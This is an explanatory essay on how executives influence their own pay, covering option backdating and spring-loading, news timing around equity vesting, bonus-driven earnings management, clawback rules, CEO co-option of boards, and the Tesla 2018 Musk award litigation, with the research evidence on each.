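Suppose a company's shares start the month at $50, fall to $40 on the 12th and are back at $50 on the 30th, when the committee awards the chief executive 100,000 options. The exercise price should be $50, but backdating the grant to the 12th lowers it to $40. If the shares later reach $60, the correctly dated options would yield a profit of $1 million and the backdated ones $2 million. Shareholders bear the cost of the difference, because the company receives $4 million for shares that should have brought in $5 million. If the shares are at $45 instead, the correctly dated options would be worthless, but the backdated ones would still yield $500,000.

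The committee could have openly awarded more options or set a lower exercise price. In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) reports that, according to a pay consultant, committees avoid this because past awards and industry norms often determine the number of options, the company's option plan limits it, and shareholders object to discounted options. Accounting rules at the time also discouraged discounts, because a company recorded no expense for options granted at the market price but had to record any discount as an expense, which would be $1 million in the example. Backdating gave the executive the discount without the company recording the expense.

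The SEC treated the missing expense as fraud. In 2003 it alleged that an administrator at Peregrine Systems, a software company, had looked back over the months between board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. The SEC said Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) describes this case and one at Mercury Interactive, where investigators found 49 instances of backdating between 1996 and 2002.

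### How researchers detected backdating

Outsiders could not tell from a single award whether it had been timed, because any company might grant options on a day when its share price happens to be low. In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) studied 620 awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Over the 50 trading days after an award, the shares beat the market by more than 2 per cent on average. Investors could not have been reacting to the awards, which stayed secret for months. Yermack concluded that executives received options shortly before good news. In an earlier version of the paper, Yermack (1995) also found signs that companies delayed awards until after bad news.

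Lie later gathered 5,977 awards from 1992 to 2002. He looked most closely at 1,668 that did not fall near the anniversary of the previous year's award, since an executive has more freedom to choose the date of an unscheduled award. In the thirty days before these awards, the shares did 3 per cent worse than expected, with most of the shortfall in the last ten days. They did 2 per cent better than expected in the ten days after the awards, and almost another 2 per cent better in the twenty days after that. The pattern grew stronger over the decade, even though Yermack had drawn attention to it in 1997.

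Lie tested whether executives were choosing the award dates in advance by separating the part of each company's return that market-wide movements would predict from the part specific to the company. A chief executive may know that the company's profits are about to disappoint investors, but has no comparable inside knowledge of the whole market. Yet the market-driven part was also unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. If executives were choosing the dates in advance, they must have been remarkably good at forecasting the market.

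Hindsight can produce this pattern without any skill. If someone looks back over last month and picks the day with the lowest share price, the price will have fallen before that day and risen after it. Shares also tend to fall when the market falls, so the chosen day will often be a low point for the market too. Lie therefore proposed that people had picked at least some of the grant dates afterwards. Three pay specialists told him they knew of grant dates that preceded the decision to make the award. One had sat on a large company's compensation committee when it was asked to ratify such an award.

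Lie's evidence concerned awards in general and did not show which companies had backdated. It also did not rule out that executives can predict the market from one week to the next. Other researchers had found that insiders' trades contain information about the market over longer periods, but Lie knew of no evidence that insiders could forecast it over days or weeks.

### The test provided by a two-day reporting rule

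A change in the law made it possible to tell backdating from well-timed grants. Before 29 August 2002, many executives reported their options to the SEC only after the company's financial year ended. From that date they had to report within two business days. The new deadline made it hard to choose a grant date several weeks in the past, but an executive could still receive options just before good news. If good forecasting explained the price pattern, the pattern should have continued after the deadline changed.

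Heron and Lie compared unscheduled grants to chief executives before and after the change. The table gives the average abnormal returns for these grants, meaning returns above or below what market-wide movements would predict.

| Unscheduled grants | Thirty trading days up to the grant | Thirty trading days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, January 2000 to August 2002 | −5.61% | +3.67% |
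| Larger companies, August 2002 to November 2004 | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| Smaller companies, August 2002 to November 2004 | −1.79% | +3.85% |

At larger companies, most of the pattern disappeared. Corporate scandals such as Enron might have made executives more cautious in the same years, so Heron and Lie also compared grants by how quickly executives reported them. They found no reliable pattern around grants reported within one day. When executives took two days, the abnormal return was -0.42 per cent on the grant date and 0.69 per cent the day after. The pattern was strongest among grants reported four or more days later. About a fifth of all reports broke the two-day rule.

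Executives who file promptly may also be less inclined to time their grants or the company's news, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate backdating. The timing of price changes provides further evidence. When executives reported on the third day, the reliable price changes all came before the report, while they could still choose the grant date. Among two-day reports, however, the shares also rose on the third day, when it was too late to backdate.

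We cannot tell how much the rule affected smaller companies, because the earlier data covered only larger ones. Even under the rule, smaller companies' shares rose by nearly 4 per cent after a grant. Heron and Lie suggested that small companies have more to gain from choosing a date because their share prices are volatile. At larger companies, there is strong evidence that backdating produced most of the original pattern.

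A price pattern alone does not show who wanted the favourable date. Lucian Bebchuk, Yaniv Grinstein and Urs Peyer examined this question in *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (2010) by counting grants made at the lowest price of the month. These "lucky" grants were associated with boards that lacked a majority of independent directors and with long-serving chief executives, as one would expect if influence over the board mattered. Independent directors also received lucky grants, so some of the people supervising the practice benefited from it.

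### Grants timed around company news

Even when a grant is correctly dated, an executive can gain by receiving it shortly before good news (spring-loading) or just after bad news (bullet-dodging). Suppose the shares trade at $50 and the company is about to announce a contract that will raise them to $55. If the executive is granted an option today with an exercise price of $50, that price will be $5 below the market price within days.

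Many companies responded to the backdating scandal by fixing their grant dates in advance. This prevents backdating, but the chief executive also knows exactly when a low share price would be useful. *Right on Schedule* (Robert Daines, Grant McQueen and Robert Schonlau, 2018) found that shares still did unusually badly before scheduled grants and unusually well afterwards. The pattern was related to how much chief executives stood to gain and how able they were to influence the price. Companies had changed both the content and the timing of their announcements.

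The University of South Carolina's *CEO Stock Option Timing and the Positivity of Information Releases* (2019) summarises work that also found a change in tone. Company press releases used less positive language in the six weeks before chief executives received options, especially when the executives were underpaid or worked in industries that gave them more discretion. The language may sometimes reflect real trouble at the company, but that doesn't easily explain why the trouble would come just before a grant.

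In November 2021, SEC staff issued accounting guidance on spring-loaded awards. The staff told companies with undisclosed good news to consider whether the current share price was a fair basis for valuing an award. In the example, a company might have to value the options as if the shares were worth more than $50. The guidance raises the reported cost of the award but does not prohibit it.

A disclosure rule, Item 402(x) of the SEC's regulations, followed in December 2022. It requires companies to describe how they time option grants in relation to undisclosed information, and to list in a table the options granted to top executives from four business days before certain reports until one business day after them. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, explains that the table includes the percentage change in the share price when the information came out. Readers can therefore see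 whether an award came just before the price jumped.

The rule remains in force while the SEC considers its November 2026 proposals to cut pay disclosure. Its main weakness is the narrow window. A company that knows in March about a contract it will announce in May can grant options in April and leave them out of the table. The rule also covers only options and similar awards, not ordinary share grants, although an executive who is due a fixed dollar amount in shares also benefits from a low price on the grant date.

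### Raising the share price when equity vests

An executive who plans to sell shares when they vest gains from a temporary rise in the price. Suppose 200,000 shares vest in March, and cutting research would raise the price by $1 that month but lower it by $2 after three years. An executive who sells in March gains $200,000 from the cut, while one who must hold the shares for three years loses $400,000.

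Testing whether executives respond to this incentive is difficult because a chief executive might sell shares and cut research for the same reason, such as a lack of promising projects. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen therefore studied the equity due to vest in each quarter instead of the equity sold. Companies usually set vesting schedules several years ahead, so a committee that granted shares in 2005 could hardly have known whether the company would have good research projects in the second quarter of 2008.

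In quarters when more equity vested, companies' spending on research and on buildings and equipment grew more slowly. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts, and the companies issued more optimistic guidance. A 2013 working paper from the same project estimated that research spending grew more slowly at a company at the 75th percentile for vesting equity than at one at the 25th. The difference was 0.11 per cent of total assets, or 37 per cent of average growth. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is $11 million.

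Executives can also save up good news. Edmans, Luis Goncalves-Pinto, Moqi Groen-Xu and Yanbo Wang (2018) found in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* that companies released 20 per cent more discretionary news, which they can choose when to announce, in months when the vesting schedule predicted that the chief executive would sell shares. The increase came entirely from positive items, and announcements fell in the months before and after. Routine news with required release dates did not increase, so the companies were not simply having busier months.

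The additional news raised the share price temporarily, and chief executives sold shortly afterwards. In the signal-jamming model, investors expect the good news and discount it. Actual investors may partly do this, since the 2013 working paper found that shares rose less than usual when a company with a lot of vesting equity narrowly beat its profit forecast. But the temporary rise in price after the news releases suggests the discount was too small.

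Slower research growth may not have hurt shareholders, because some of the projects may have been wasteful. In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (2022), Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang therefore studied what happened later. When more equity was vesting, companies were more likely to buy back their own shares or announce an acquisition. More vesting equity was also associated with worse share returns in the two to three years after buybacks and the four years after acquisitions, and with larger later write-downs of what companies had bought.

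Chief executives often justify a buyback by saying that the shares are cheap. Those in the study sold their own shares soon after spending the company's money on buybacks, which is hard to reconcile with believing the shares were cheap. The vesting studies provide better evidence of cause than a comparison of well-paid and poorly paid executives, because fixed schedules rule out the most obvious alternative explanation. However, they do not measure executives' intentions, and vesting might coincide with other events in a company's planning cycle.

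### Moving profit across a bonus threshold

Annual bonuses create a different incentive, because many depend on reported profit. Profit includes accruals, the adjustments accountants make when a company earns income or incurs costs before or after cash changes hands. A company that has sold goods on credit, for example, must estimate how many customers will never pay. A higher estimate lowers this year's profit and, if the customers do pay, raises next year's.

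Suppose a chief executive receives 2 per cent of any profit between $100 million and $150 million. If profit is heading for $170 million, the last $20 million adds nothing to the bonus, so the executive would like to move it into next year. If profit is heading for $120 million, shifting $20 million from next year into this one would add $400,000 to this year's bonus. If it is heading for $60 million, the $100 million threshold may be out of reach. The executive then loses no bonus by recording as many costs as possible now, which makes next year's threshold easier to pass.

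Paul Healy found evidence of this behaviour in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1985). Accruals lowered a company's reported profit about 90% of the time when its results were above the bonus limit or below the threshold, but only slightly more than half the time when its results were between the two.

Part of this pattern may come from Healy's method. Large negative accruals reduce profit, so a company that has them is more likely to end up below the threshold, whatever the executive intended. In *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (1995), Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan used better data on bonuses. They again found that executives held profit back at the upper limit, but found no evidence of manipulation below the threshold. The result for the upper limit is therefore more reliable.

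### Why studies of equity and false accounts disagree

As equity became a larger part of executive pay, researchers asked whether it led to misleading accounts. Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon (2006), in *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management*, measured the incentive as

gain from a 1% rise in the share price / (that gain + salary + bonus).

A chief executive's incentive to raise the share price can be measured as the gain from a 1 per cent rise, divided by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. A chief executive with $200 million in shares and $2 million in salary and bonus would gain $2 million, so the ratio is ½. Companies with higher ratios made greater use of discretionary accruals, the part of accruals that sales and assets do not explain. In years of high accruals, chief executives also exercised unusually large numbers of options and sold more shares.

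Other studies found no such link. *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (2006), by Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew, compared companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with companies it had not, and found no consistent relationship between equity incentives and fraud. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (2010), by Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker, matched chief executives who worked in similar conditions but had different amounts of equity. It found some evidence that irregularities were less common where equity incentives were stronger.

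These studies measured different kinds of behaviour, and an executive who would bias an estimate to help the share price might never consider inventing a sale. Discretionary accruals can capture small, legal adjustments, but fast growth can also raise them, which can look like manipulation. Fraud cases are much more serious, and researchers see only those the SEC discovers and pursues.

The choice of comparison companies also affects the results. Large, growing companies tend to give more equity and have accounts that are harder to prepare, which can create a link between equity and reporting even if the equity has no effect on the accounts. Matching companies removes differences that researchers can observe, but it may also discard much of the variation needed to detect an effect.

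Equity can also discourage manipulation, because an executive who holds many shares loses heavily if investors discover it. In *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013), Armstrong, Larcker, Gaizka Ormazabal and Daniel Taylor separately measured how much executives gain from a higher share price and how much they gain from a more volatile one. Options reward volatility because the holder benefits from a large rise but can let the option lapse after a fall. Misreporting was strongly related to the gain from volatility, and once they accounted for this, the gain from a higher price explained little.

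The total amount of equity an executive holds is therefore a poor guide to whether they will distort the accounts. It matters more how soon they can sell and how much of any later fall in the share price they will bear. This also fits the vesting studies, where behaviour changed in the months or quarters when executives could sell.

### Taking pay back after a restatement

A clawback lets a company recover pay that an executive received because of incorrectly reported results. Suppose a company paid an executive a $3 million bonus based on a reported profit of $500 million. If the correct profit was $450 million, and the bonus formula pays $2.4 million at that level, the executive owes the company $600,000.

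The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allowed the SEC to recover pay from chief executives and chief financial officers, but only after a restatement that resulted from misconduct. In October 2022 the SEC adopted a broader rule under the Dodd-Frank Act. Stock exchanges must now require listed companies to recover excess pay from their executive officers for the three years before a restatement becomes necessary. Companies had to adopt recovery policies by December 2023. They must normally seek recovery even from an executive who did nothing wrong, which leaves the board little discretion to excuse a chief executive it likes. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) keeps a separate item on reporting these recoveries.

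Evidence on how clawbacks affect behaviour comes mainly from companies that adopted them voluntarily before the rule. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu (2012) found that these companies had fewer restatements afterwards. Their accounts may have improved, but a restatement triggers a clawback, so executives also have more reason to resist admitting an error. Companies that volunteered may also have been improving their controls anyway.

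The same researchers found in 2015 that companies manipulated accruals less after adopting clawbacks but relied more on business decisions that raise short-term profit, such as cutting research or advertising. Auditors can challenge an unrealistic estimate of unpaid bills, but a company that has actually spent less on research can report the saving accurately, which leaves no misstatement to correct and no grounds for a clawback.

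Clawbacks also miss much of the timing described above. The SEC's rule covers pay that depends on financial results, including share returns, but not shares or options that vest only because the executive stays at the company. An executive who releases good news early and sells newly vested shares has usually not caused an accounting error that would trigger a clawback. Longer holding periods address this more directly. The 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code recommended that executives wait at least five years from the grant before selling, so they bear more of the later fall if they have raised the price only temporarily. Risk-averse executives will want higher pay in return, because they have to leave more of their wealth in one company for longer.

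## How chief executives select and win over their directors

Chief executives can also influence the directors who judge them. They can help choose new directors, so that the people setting their pay are sympathetic from the start, and they can win the goodwill of existing directors through flattery, agreement and favours. Ruth and Daniel could try only the second method, since they had no say in who their manager was.

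Shareholders legally elect the board, but they almost always approve the list of candidates that the board puts forward. The exceptions are the few contests in which dissident shareholders propose rivals. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, pointed out that the chief executive at the very least approves the list.

### Why success weakens supervision

Directors who fear losing a good chief executive may let him influence board appointments. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice of new directors as a negotiation between the existing directors and the chief executive. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he is compared with possible successors.

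Suppose a good chief executive is worth $20 million a year to a company, a bad one is worth nothing, and a successor would be worth $10 million. Directors who monitor closely will find out which kind they have and replace a bad one. The table compares a new chief executive with one who has had several good years.

| | Newcomer | After several good years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chief executive is good | 50% | 90% |
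| Expected value without monitoring | $10 million | $18 million |
| Expected value with close monitoring | $15 million | $19 million |
| Gain from monitoring | $5 million | $1 million |

The newcomer has no bargaining power, because the company could hire a successor and be no worse off. The proven chief executive is worth $8 million more than a successor even without monitoring, so if he threatens to leave unless the next two directors are people he likes, the board does better to agree and give up the $1 million. He wants friendly directors because close monitoring might lead the board to fire him.

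This makes the evidence on boards hard to interpret. Success gives a chief executive both higher pay and more say over appointments, so the two would be correlated even if friendly directors never overpaid anyone. The bargain also creates a later risk, because in the example there is still a 10 per cent chance that the good years were luck, and a friendly board will be slower to notice if they were.

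### Who joins the board

In the 1990s, many chief executives openly helped choose directors. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied appointments at US companies between 1994 and 1996. They counted a chief executive as involved if he sat on the nominating committee or the company had none. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" directors, who are outsiders with a conflict of interest, such as a lawyer whose firm works for the company.

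Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of independent directors when the chief executive had helped choose them. Investors apparently expected less of these directors. An earlier version of Shivdasani and Yermack's paper suggests that investors may also have reacted this way because these directors were more likely to sit on many other boards and so had less time for each.

Chief executives may also prefer directors who resemble them. *Who Shall Govern?* (James Westphal and Edward Zajac, 1995) used data on large US companies from 1986 to 1991 to compare new directors with the chief executive and the existing board on characteristics such as age, education and professional background. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive where he was powerful, and the other directors where the board was more powerful. The chief executive's pay became more generous as the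 board grew more like him.

A chief executive's friend can qualify as an independent director, because the usual legal definition excludes people with financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive, but not those with social ties. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), a study of Fortune 100 companies, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim also looked for backgrounds that directors shared with the chief executive, such as having attended the same university, served in the same branch of the military or come from the same region. By the usual definition, 87 per cent of boards were independent, but only 62 per cent were when they also counted social ties.

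The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more willing to dismiss them for poor results. But two people who went to the same university may never have met, so the measure captures only the likelihood of a friendship.

Coles and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. They called these directors co-opted, whether or not they were legally independent. Their data, from 1996 to 2010, covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. On average, 69 per cent of directors were independent, but 47 per cent were co-opted.

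A typical increase in co-option (one standard deviation) amounts to about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. It went with

- a fall of almost two thirds in the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal,
- a 7 per cent rise in the chief executive's pay, or about $345,000 a year, and
- a 3 per cent rise in investment in buildings and equipment.

Coles and colleagues found that pay at these companies was no more sensitive to performance, and perhaps less, so the higher pay does not seem to compensate chief executives for bearing more risk. The result for investment is weaker because it disappeared when they compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time.

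The share of independent directors explained little about chief executives' dismissals or level of pay. Coles and colleagues found that independent directors who had joined the board after the chief executive were associated with weak supervision, while those who had joined before were associated with strong supervision. This difference may explain why earlier research found so little benefit from independent boards.

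Long-serving chief executives have more co-opted directors simply because time has passed, but the results held after the researchers removed the effect of tenure. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargain is harder to rule out. A chief executive with an excellent record will have had more say over appointments, and directors also have good reason to forgive one bad year. The study controlled for recent profits and share returns, but these only partly capture what directors believe about a chief executive's ability. Its measure of dismissal is also crude, because it counts every chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out.

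### Winning over the directors already there

Chief executives can also win over directors they did not choose. Westphal's *Board Games* (1998) used surveys of chief executives and directors to study what happened when boards became more independent, for example by adding outsiders or appointing a separate chair. Chief executives responded with more ingratiation, such as compliments and personal favours, and tried harder to persuade directors of their views. Where they did this, greater independence did less to restrain their pay or change the company's strategy.

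The theory of influence activities would predict this. A chief executive whose friends fill the board has little need to win directors over, but has more reason to try once independent directors replace those friends. A reform that makes boards more independent can therefore remove the influence that comes from having friends on the board, while increasing the return on winning directors over.

Flattery also helps people join boards. In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006), Westphal and Ithai Stern found that managers who ingratiated themselves with their own chief executive were more likely to get seats on other boards where he served or had connections. Flattery could make up for the lack of an elite education or social background. Women and members of ethnic minorities had to flatter more to get the same result.

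Westphal and Stern's *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* (2007) found that directors who ingratiated themselves with fellow directors and did less to monitor management were more likely to get further board appointments through those colleagues. Women and minority directors gained less from ingratiation and lost more by challenging management.

Directors are agents too, with careers to protect. Suppose a seat on another board pays $300,000 a year, and opposing a pay rise for the chief executive would reduce a director's chance of getting that seat by 10 percentage points. Opposition would cost the director an expected $30,000 a year. If the director owns 0.01 per cent of the company's shares, blocking a $5 million rise would be worth only $500 to them.

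Surveys can record behavior that proxy statements do not, such as how often a chief executive praises a director's judgment or agrees with an opinion he does not share. Asking both people provides a check on each one's memory and honesty. But people may be unwilling to admit to flattery, its targets may not notice it when it is done well, and a compliment can be sincere. In the surveys, ingratiation is correlated with lenient boards and new appointments, but something else may explain part of the link, because nobody randomly assigned chief executives to flatter, as de Janvry and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators in China. For instance, sociable people may both give more compliments and make better colleagues.

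### What the independence rules achieved

After Enron and other corporate scandals, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. They also restricted the chief executive's role in nominating directors and required independent directors to decide executive pay. Some companies already complied and others had to change, so researchers could compare the two groups.

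In *CEO Compensation and Board Structure* (2009), Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein estimated that chief executives' pay fell 17 per cent more at companies that had lacked a majority of independent directors than at companies that already had one. The fall was larger where no big outside shareholder sat on the board, which suggests that the new directors had the most effect where supervision had been weakest.

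Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan re-examined the result in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (2012) and found that two of the 865 companies accounted for 74 per cent of the estimated fall in pay. Without those two, the fall would have been only about 4 per cent.

So few companies can affect the results this much because researchers usually analyse the logarithm of pay, which measures proportional changes. If a chief executive's pay drops from $10 million to $1, as when a wealthy founder takes a token salary, the logarithm falls by about 16. A 17 per cent cut lowers it by only 0.19. The founder's pay cut therefore counts as much as 17 per cent cuts at more than 80 companies, although it may have nothing to do with the board.

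Guthrie and colleagues also found that requiring an independent compensation committee raised pay. They concluded that their evidence counted against the managerial power view, which attributes high pay largely to executives' influence over boards. But the rules changed only directors' formal independence. If friendship, gratitude and the hope of other appointments also matter, a legally independent majority might not lower pay even where the chief executive has a lot of influence.

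The rules may even have increased co-option. Suppose a board of nine has four independent directors, and three of the nine joined after the chief executive took office. If the company complies by adding two independent directors, six of the eleven directors are independent, but the co-opted share has risen from three of nine (33 per cent) to five of eleven (45 per cent).

Coles and colleagues used this side effect to test whether co-option itself weakens supervision. These companies were adding directors because the exchanges required it, not because a successful chief executive had bargained for them. The results were broadly the same as before, which strengthens the case that co-option itself matters. The test is imperfect because the rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed much else at the same time, including how much chief executives could influence nominations.

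### Tesla's 2018 award to Elon Musk

In the lawsuit over Elon Musk's pay at the carmaker Tesla, directors testified under oath about matters that researchers can usually only ask about in surveys. In 2018, Tesla granted Musk options in 12 parts, each covering 1 per cent of its shares. For each part to vest, the company's market value had to rise by a further $50 billion, and Tesla had to meet a target for revenue or profit. The award could be worth up to $55.8 billion and was 250 times as large as the median award at comparable companies.

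Shareholder Richard Tornetta sued, and the case went to Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery. Delaware judges normally leave pay to the board, but when a controlling shareholder is on the other side of the deal, they can require the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. McCormick (2024), in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, ruled that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of this award, although he owned only 21.9 per cent of it.

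Musk and his brother Kimbal did not vote on the award, and another director was mostly on leave. That left six directors, four of whom formed the compensation committee.

| Director | Joined | Ties described in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis (committee chair) | 2007 | At least $75 million in Musk's other companies; had known him for over 15 years |
| Antonio Gracias | 2007 | Over $1 billion in Musk's companies; close friend who spent family holidays with him |
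| Brad Buss | 2009 | No personal ties; owed about 44% of his wealth to Musk's companies |
| Robyn Denholm | 2014 | No personal ties; later made $280 million by selling some of the options Tesla had paid her |
| James Murdoch | 2017 | Long-standing friend, recruited to the board on a family holiday |
| Linda Johnson Rice | 2017 | None |

McCormick found that Gracias, Murdoch and Kimbal Musk were not independent of Elon Musk. With him, they made up half of the active board. She judged Ehrenpreis, Buss and Denholm mainly by how they had behaved over his pay award. Another judge had earlier praised Denholm as a strong independent voice when Tesla bought SolarCity, a company Musk chaired. A director who has stood up to a chief executive before can evidently still defer to him on a later decision.

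Tesla's board would have scored close to the average company's on the co-option measure, because four of its eight active directors joined after Musk became chief executive in 2008. The measure counts Johnson Rice, who had no ties to Musk, as co-opted, but excludes Gracias and Ehrenpreis because they joined in 2007, when Musk was already chairman but not yet chief executive.

McCormick found almost no evidence of negotiation. Musk proposed the size of the award, and the board didn't seriously consider any other figure until he lowered it himself six months later. He set the timetable or made late changes before six of the ten meetings that discussed the award. Tesla's general counsel, who had been Musk's divorce lawyer, carried messages between him and the committee. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." The committee also avoided the usual comparison with other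 companies, which would have shown how unusual the award was.

The defendants argued that shareholders had got an excellent deal, since Musk would receive about 6 per cent of the company only if he added $600 billion to its value. McCormick replied that Musk's existing shares would earn him over $10 billion for each $50 billion increase, and that he had made clear he did not intend to leave. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the chief executive gets concessions because the board might otherwise lose him, but Tesla's directors never asked whether they needed the award to keep Musk. They might reasonably have required more of his time in return, since he was dividing it between Tesla and his rocket company SpaceX, but they never proposed such a condition.

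Shareholders other than the Musk brothers had approved the award in 2018. McCormick gave that vote little weight because Tesla had described key directors to shareholders as independent and had left out important details of the process. In January 2024 she cancelled the whole award.

Tesla asked its shareholders to vote again that June. According to WLF (2025), a legal foundation that supported Musk's side in the appeal, 72 per cent of disinterested shareholders voted for the award. This vote is better evidence of what shareholders wanted than the first, because by then they could read the judge's findings. But Tesla's value had already risen sharply, so they were deciding whether to pay for past success, not whether the award had been necessary. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation* explains that McCormick refused to change her decision, holding that a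 later vote could not cure the conflict of interest and that Tesla had again misled shareholders.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), the court held that cancelling the award could not return everyone to their original positions, that gains on Musk's existing shares could not count as payment for six years of work, and that cancellation was unfair to him. The court did not decide whether the directors had acted wrongly, saying that the justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O’Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). McCormick's findings about the directors therefore stand, but the higher court has not endorsed them.

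In November 2025, a month before that ruling, shareholders approved another award worth up to $1 trillion. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk’s 2018 Tesla Incentive Package* notes that the new award's terms ruled out a "double dip" if Musk also got the 2018 options back. He exercised those options on 16 June 2026. He bought about 304 million shares at $23.34 each when the market price was $404.66, for a paper gain of about $116 billion, according to filings summarised in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克行权特斯拉2018年薪酬方案 账面收益高达1160亿美元* (2026). He cannot sell the shares until January 2028.

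## Whether high executive pay reflects influence or competition for talent

In 2014 the median chief executive of an S&P 500 company earned $10.1 million, about six times as much as in 1980, according to *Executive Compensation: A Survey of Theory and Evidence* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017). To explain this, some economists emphasize executives' influence over their boards (the managerial power view), while others emphasize competition for scarce talent and the need for incentives (the efficient contracting view). Backdated options and generous peer lists are hard to explain without some influence, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of executives' pay it explains.

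### Pay limited by outrage

Lucian Bebchuk, Jesse Fried and David Walker set out the managerial power view in a 2002 article, and Bebchuk and Fried developed it in their book *Pay Without Performance* (2004). In their account, directors gain little by resisting a chief executive, markets restrain pay only loosely, and the main limit is outrage, meaning the embarrassment and lost shareholder support that follow when outsiders notice that an executive is getting too much. *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (Bebchuk and Fried 2003) cites a study in which chief executives whose pay attracted bad press between 1992 and 1994 received relatively small raises afterwards.

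If public outrage limits executive pay, executives have reason to take money in forms that outsiders overlook, which Bebchuk and Fried call camouflage. The telecoms company WorldCom lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, more than $400 million at 2.15 per cent interest. He would have paid over 5 per cent elsewhere, a difference worth more than $11 million a year on $400 million. WorldCom left this benefit out of its pay tables but disclosed the loans elsewhere in its filings, and the press ignored them until the company's accounting scandal.

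Influence would also explain payments that no contract required. When Jill Barad resigned under pressure as head of the toy maker Mattel, her contract entitled her to a termination payment of $26.4 million. The board also forgave a $4.2 million loan and gave her $3.3 million to cover the tax on another loan, though it could have dismissed her without doing either. Bebchuk and Fried accept that such a payment may sometimes benefit shareholders, if directors loyal to a failing chief executive would otherwise refuse to remove her. But in that case the payment is necessary because of her influence.

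The view that high pay reflects influence predicts higher pay where executives have more power, and several studies cited by Bebchuk and Fried found this pattern. Chief executives who also chaired the board earned 20 to 40 per cent more. Where the largest outside shareholder's stake was twice as big, pay other than salary was 12 to 14 per cent lower. These are correlations, and boards may both pay their best chief executives more and appoint them as chair.

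### Matching talent to large companies

In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier explained how boards that serve shareholders faithfully could pay chief executives so highly. In their model, companies compete for chief executives of differing talent, and talent raises a company's value in proportion to the company's size. The same person is therefore worth more to a larger company, and the largest companies hire the best people.

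Suppose company A is worth $100 billion and company B is worth $10 billion. The better of two candidates would add 0.05 per cent more to the value of either company than the other would, which is $50 million at A and $5 million at B. B would pay up to $5 million extra for the better candidate, so A must offer at least that much extra to hire her. If both companies double in value, B's limit rises to $10 million and A must match it, even though neither candidate has become more able.

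With many companies and candidates, and with exponents that Gabaix and Landier estimated from US data, the result is roughly

pay = D × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own company)^(1/3),

where D depends on how talent varies among top executives. In any one year, a company eight times as large as another pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every large company grows eightfold, pay grows eightfold too, because they are all bidding more for the same people.

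Between 1980 and 2003, the market value of large US companies rose about sixfold, and so did chief executives' pay. Gabaix and Landier's model of competition for talent can therefore account for the whole increase, even if chief executives differ little in talent. They calculated that a $25 billion company that replaced the 250th-best chief executive with the best for a year would gain only 0.016 per cent in value, or $4 million. The best would still earn more than six times as much as the 250th, because even a small percentage gain is worth a lot to the largest companies.

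The link between company value and CEO pay held during the financial crisis. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that company values fell 17 per cent and pay fell 28 per cent between 2007 and 2009. Over the next two years, company values rose 19 per cent and pay rose 22 per cent.

Bebchuk and Fried can explain the same link differently. Rising share prices give boards a convenient justification for raises, and shareholders who are getting richer are less likely to object. Company profits rose only two and a half times between 1980 and 2003. The rest of the sixfold increase in market value came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit, which an individual chief executive can do little to bring about. Gabaix and Landier tested whether pay rose most after good returns at badly governed companies, as it should if booms let executives take more, and found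 no sign that it did. Pay was only 11.4 per cent higher where governance was two standard deviations worse. They warned that their governance measure was imprecise, which would make the true effect larger than their estimate.

### Pay for luck

An oil company earns more when the oil price rises, however well its chief executive performs. A board that wanted to reward only the executive's contribution would try to filter out such gains. In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan isolated the part of company performance that came from outside causes, such as oil prices and exchange rates, and found that pay rose with it. Bebchuk and Fried report that the two had also found more of this pay for luck at companies where no outside shareholder owned at least 5 per cent.

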